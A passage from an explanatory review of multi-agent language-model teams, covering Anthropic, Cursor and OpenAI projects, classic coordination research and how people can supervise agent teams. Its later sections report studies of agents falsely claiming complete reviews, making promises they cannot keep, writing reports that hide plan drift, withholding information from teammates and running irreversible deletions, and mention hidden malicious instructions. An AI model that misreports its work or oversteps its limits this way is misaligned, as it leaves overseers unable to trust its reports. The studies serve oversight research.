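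According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave vague assignments, subagents repeated each other's searches. Anthropic responded with more detailed instructions, and the lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an answer format, advice on sources and tools, and clear limits on its task. It also follows guidelines on how much effort each kind of question needs.

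People also tested the answers. They noticed that the agents tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in searches over more authoritative sources such as academic papers, a tendency Anthropic's automatic tests had missed. Because this testing took place during development, it does not show how well a person could supervise the agents during a particular search.

In Anthropic's own evaluation, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent running on Claude Opus 4. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using more tokens. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget, the best kind of team did only 9% better than a single agent at web research.

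Anthropic warned that the design was a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding. Its later guide, *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, gives the example of a subagent that finds a security flaw affecting another subagent's work on a program's design. The lead agent has to notice the connection and pass on the finding, and important details often get lost after several such handoffs.

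When tasks can proceed independently for a long time, the guide suggests letting agents claim work from a shared queue. This reduces the lead agent's workload, but it also means that no single agent follows all the work closely.

### Coding teams with and without a leader

Anthropic tried a team without a leader in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

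This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling the kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and a random selection with the new one. Different agents then found errors in different files and could work in parallel again.

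Carlini mostly left the agents alone and controlled their work through automatic tests. When new features began to break older ones, Carlini required changes to pass stricter checks before agents could submit them. The established compiler gave these agents an unusually reliable standard, much like the trusted program in the physics project. Without such a standard, agents could pass an incomplete set of tests and still not do what the supervisor wanted.

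Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, also began with agents of equal status but abandoned the arrangement. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through a shared file, with locks to stop two from claiming the same task. Some agents held a lock too long or failed to release it, and a team of 20 slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and instead rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

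Cursor replaced the flat team with planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start other planners for particular areas. Each worker completes its task without coordinating with the others. At the end of a cycle, another agent judges whether the work should continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The company also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it slowed the work more than it helped.

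One of these teams wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. A person reviewing 500 lines an hour would need more than 2,000 hours to read it all, or about a year of full-time work. Cursor reports that its agents still need fresh starts to counter drift, but says little about what people checked during the run or how they would have noticed if the agents had departed from the plan.

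Neither project ran a controlled comparison of its final team with a single agent or another arrangement on the same work. Carlini's flat team succeeded partly because good tests divided the job into separate errors, while Cursor's project had no such ready-made division, so planners had to divide it. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a team can do without a leader when each agent can find its next task some other way, such as from a set of tests.

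### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI used a much larger team for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 hours of agent work. A person who spent one minute reviewing each of those hours would need more than seven years of full-time work.

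Nobody had to review the work that way to trust the result, because a computer could check the finished proof. An agent's wrong idea could waste time but could not make an invalid proof pass. The figures for agents and hours do not show how the team divided the work, what the agents shared, or what people checked along the way.

A proof checker also covers only part of what a supervisor may care about. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Checking the proof cannot settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from. To answer that kind of question, a supervisor would need records of what the agents had read and used.

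## Arguments over whether the old results carry over

Researchers disagree about how much of the older work applies to agents that run on language models. Unlike the early agents, these write their own plans and talk to each other in ordinary sentences. Some researchers want builders to adopt the older protocols and algorithms. Others think capable models make much of this unnecessary, and a third group would keep the lessons about structure but drop some of the assumptions behind them.

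### The case for the old protocols

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for a decades-old field, and that builders who ignore its literature will repeat its mistakes. In Botti's example of a virtual sales team, one agent finds customers, another writes to them and a third schedules calls. Researchers already have algorithms for allocating and scheduling such work, so Botti sees no reason to rediscover them by trial and error.

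Botti makes a similar point about messages. In the 1990s, researchers designed agent languages in which every message is labeled with the act it performs, such as informing, requesting or proposing, so that a program can distinguish a promise from a suggestion. Botti accepts that ordinary language is fine for prototypes but expects more complex teams to need structured messages again. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) also favors explicit protocols and commitments over fixed workflows, which it criticizes for leaving agents little room to deal with exceptions.

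*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes an older design in which a shared document is a program that manages its own locks and versions. Language-model agents usually get a list of functions to call, with no lasting shared object behind those functions. The older design might have helped Cursor's coding agents, which sometimes failed to release their locks.

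These arguments rely on similarities between the early systems and current AI agents. Botti does not compare teams that use the old methods with teams that don't, and Rachmut and colleagues found that agents sometimes did worse when given a complete standard procedure.

### The case for leaving coordination to the models

*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between language-model agents, makes the main objection to the older languages, which is that their fixed vocabularies and brittle parsers are poorly suited to open-ended work. If an agent finds an unusual problem in a contract, the designer may not have provided a message type for it. A language model can describe the problem in ordinary language, and another will usually understand.

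Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, offers experimental support. The study compared four main ways to organize a team:

- A coordinator assigns roles, and the other agents work in parallel.
- Agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices.
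- Agents all choose at once, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks to guide them.

With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 on complex tasks, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. Its advantage was about 12% with two open-weight models. In a smaller test of all four arrangements, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, and the other two about 0.5.

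The agents could choose their own roles, but they needed to do so one after another, because those that chose at the same time tended to duplicate each other's roles. Choosing roles freely also required a capable model. In a separate test, free choice raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of the open-weight model GLM-5 from 0.574 to 0.519. Newer models may be better at choosing their own roles.

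The tasks were synthetic and a language model scored the answers, so the results may not hold for real work. The fixed order also let later agents read finished work that the coordinator's team could not see. Some of the gain may have come from that extra information and not from the freedom to choose roles.

Even if the gain is real, this freedom makes supervision harder. Across the experiments, teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, so a supervisor could not use a fixed list of responsibilities to check that an agent was covering each part of the work.

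### Keeping the structure but not every assumption

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Maksym Nechepurenko and Pavel Shuvalov propose that designers specify a team's structure separately from the agents in it. The structure includes who can send messages to whom, who decides, and when the work stops. They take this idea from older research, but list three properties of language-model agents that break its usual assumptions:

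1. An agent's output is partly random, so the same input can produce different results.
2. Messages have no guaranteed format. The receiver can expect only something close to the right form, most of the time.
3. The meaning of a message can shift as agents restate it over several rounds, even if no single step contains an obvious error.

The third property could defeat a supervisor's limit. In an invented example, a supervisor tells a lead agent, "Do not contact customers without my approval." The lead agent tells a second agent to get approval before contacting customers. The second tells a third to make sure all customer messages have approval, and the third asks the second to approve them. Each version resembles the one before, but the supervisor no longer approves anything. If each restatement had a 95% chance of preserving a limit, the limit would survive ten restatements only about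 60% of the time.

Older systems had misunderstandings too, such as the confusion over units that destroyed the Climate Orbiter. That mismatch stayed the same from one message to the next, but a shift in meaning can grow. A supervisor could reduce the risk by having software attach the original wording of every limit to each assignment, so that no agent has to restate it, though agents might still interpret the same words differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do not measure how often meanings shift, so the size of the problem is unclear.

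Their experiment tests a different part of their argument, that a team's structure affects the kinds of errors it makes. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probabilities of 100 events from a prediction market, without web search, in five team arrangements. In three of these, a group of three agents either answered separately and had their estimates averaged, debated for two rounds, or revised their answers until they nearly agreed. The other two were an orchestrator with specialists and a three-stage pipeline.

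The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.249 for every arrangement. Calibration error is high if, for example, events that the team rates as 80% likely happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well the team separates likely events from unlikely ones.

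| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Separate answers, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Revising until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The two arrangements with the most pressure to agree had the lowest resolution, as the researchers had predicted. In one case, four arrangements gave an actress an 83% to 87% chance of an award nomination, which she received, but the agents that had to agree settled on 35%. The researchers had also expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, but its calibration was second worst. They count three of their five predictions as correct, which is generous because one of the three was only partly right.

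No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that revising until agreement does worse than the others. The experiment is weak evidence that structure still matters, and it does not show which of the early assumptions hold.

### Task times and plans

Early agents promised results by particular times, and slack and progress envelopes also depend on estimates of how long work should take. The evidence on whether language-model agents can make such estimates is indirect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, but the median plan had six steps, so a plan gives little idea of how much work will follow. Until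 someone tests agents' time estimates directly, a supervisor would do better to set deadlines and envelopes from records of similar tasks. The advice to start with the result that others are waiting for still applies, because it does not depend on exact times.

The assumption that plans share a format does not hold by default. In 535 sessions where agents both kept a structured task list and described their plans in prose, the two agreed at only 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The list usually came early and followed the developer's request, whereas the prose came after the agent had read some code and covered the next few steps. Both could be accurate, but a program could not easily merge them the way partial global planning merged plans. To compare plans automatically, a supervisor would have to require one format and one level of detail.

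Even then, a plan would only partly predict what happens. The agents abandoned about 28% of their stated steps. How far they departed from their plans did not predict whether developers later changed or removed their code, so a monitor that flagged every abandoned step would probably waste the supervisor's time.

The assumption that agents choose from a known library of plans fails for most open-ended work. Botti counts freedom from a fixed library as one of the real advances of language models, but the guarantees Kaminka and Tambe proved for monitors do not cover an agent that invents a plan. A supervisor can still prohibit particular actions, which a monitor can detect without knowing the plan. It can also restrict agents to a few approved plans for the riskiest steps.

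### Honest agents with a shared goal

The duty to report under joint intention helps teammates only if the reports are true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within each model's reading limit. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of runs, the agents still missed at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

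Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the experimenters had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, the agents did not disclose that they were incomplete. The five tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates may not apply to easier work. The rates also do not show that the agents intended to deceive anyone.

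Reports can hide plan drift in another way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. The measure is coarse, because a typical report made only four claims. But the finding suggests that reports may be least informative when a supervisor most needs to know that an agent has departed from its plan.

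Promises have a similar weakness. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Four small open-weight models without tools made such promises in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they had not in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, had a combined rate of 4.4%, although it also judged the replies. Telling the small models what they could not do cut their combined rate from 46% to 25%. When they had a scheduling tool, a similar explanation made no difference.

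The promises in this study were to users, so the rates may differ for promises between teammates. But they point to a gap in Jennings's conventions, which cover what an agent must do when it drops a commitment. An agent that never had the means to keep a promise may not notice that it has a commitment to drop. GPGP agents checked their schedules before promising a result. For a language-model agent, a program could check whether the agent has the tools to keep each promise before a teammate relies on it.

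Supervisors also can't safely assume that agents share a goal, since some capable models withheld useful information from teammates even when sharing it had no downside for them. The old rules about when to share information and with whom remain useful, but a supervisor can no longer treat an agent's report or promise as sufficient evidence by itself.

### Mistakes that agents cannot undo

The vehicle-monitoring agents could share tentative conclusions because they could revise a wrong track later. Coding agents can often undo mistakes too, since version control lets them restore earlier versions of files. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders, though that is still about one for every five sessions. The figure doesn't measure damage, and some of the deletions were probably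 intended.

Agents that act outside a code repository have fewer ways to recover from errors. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn that OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can handle email, shop online and control household devices, could expose private data or permanently delete files because of a faulty tool or malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. The old tolerance for temporary errors therefore still makes sense for drafts and sandboxed work, but not for sending, buying or deleting. Agents should settle their disagreements before taking those actions.

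### Reading as the scarce resource

Early agents had limited capacity to send messages. Agents in one data center can now exchange text easily, although Wang and colleagues point out that language-model agents send longer messages than older agents did. Vehicles at sea or in the air may still have poor links. For most teams, however, reading messages is now a greater burden than sending them.

If ten agents each send a 1,000-token message to all the others, they write 10,000 tokens but read 90,000. They may also have to reread the same messages at later steps. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment, most of the tokens were input. The pipeline used about 55,000 tokens per question, compared with about 15,000 for the separate agents, mainly because its later stages had to read the earlier work.

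Summaries, deviation thresholds and Tambe's rule for when to send a message are still useful, but now because they reduce how much agents and people have to read. The supervisor's attention is the harder limit, since a team can buy more computing power but one person cannot read much faster.

Short reports take less of an overseer's attention because they leave out most of what the agents did. The final reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied referred to only about 9% of the agents' actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.2 out of 1 on average.

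Designers can now get around this because storage and transmission have become cheap. Regular reports were impractical for the evacuation team that Kaminka and colleagues monitored, but the software around a coding agent can now record every tool call as it happens, so the agent does not write the record itself. A program can check the full log for missing tests, unopened files or forbidden commands, and send the supervisor only the cases that need a decision.
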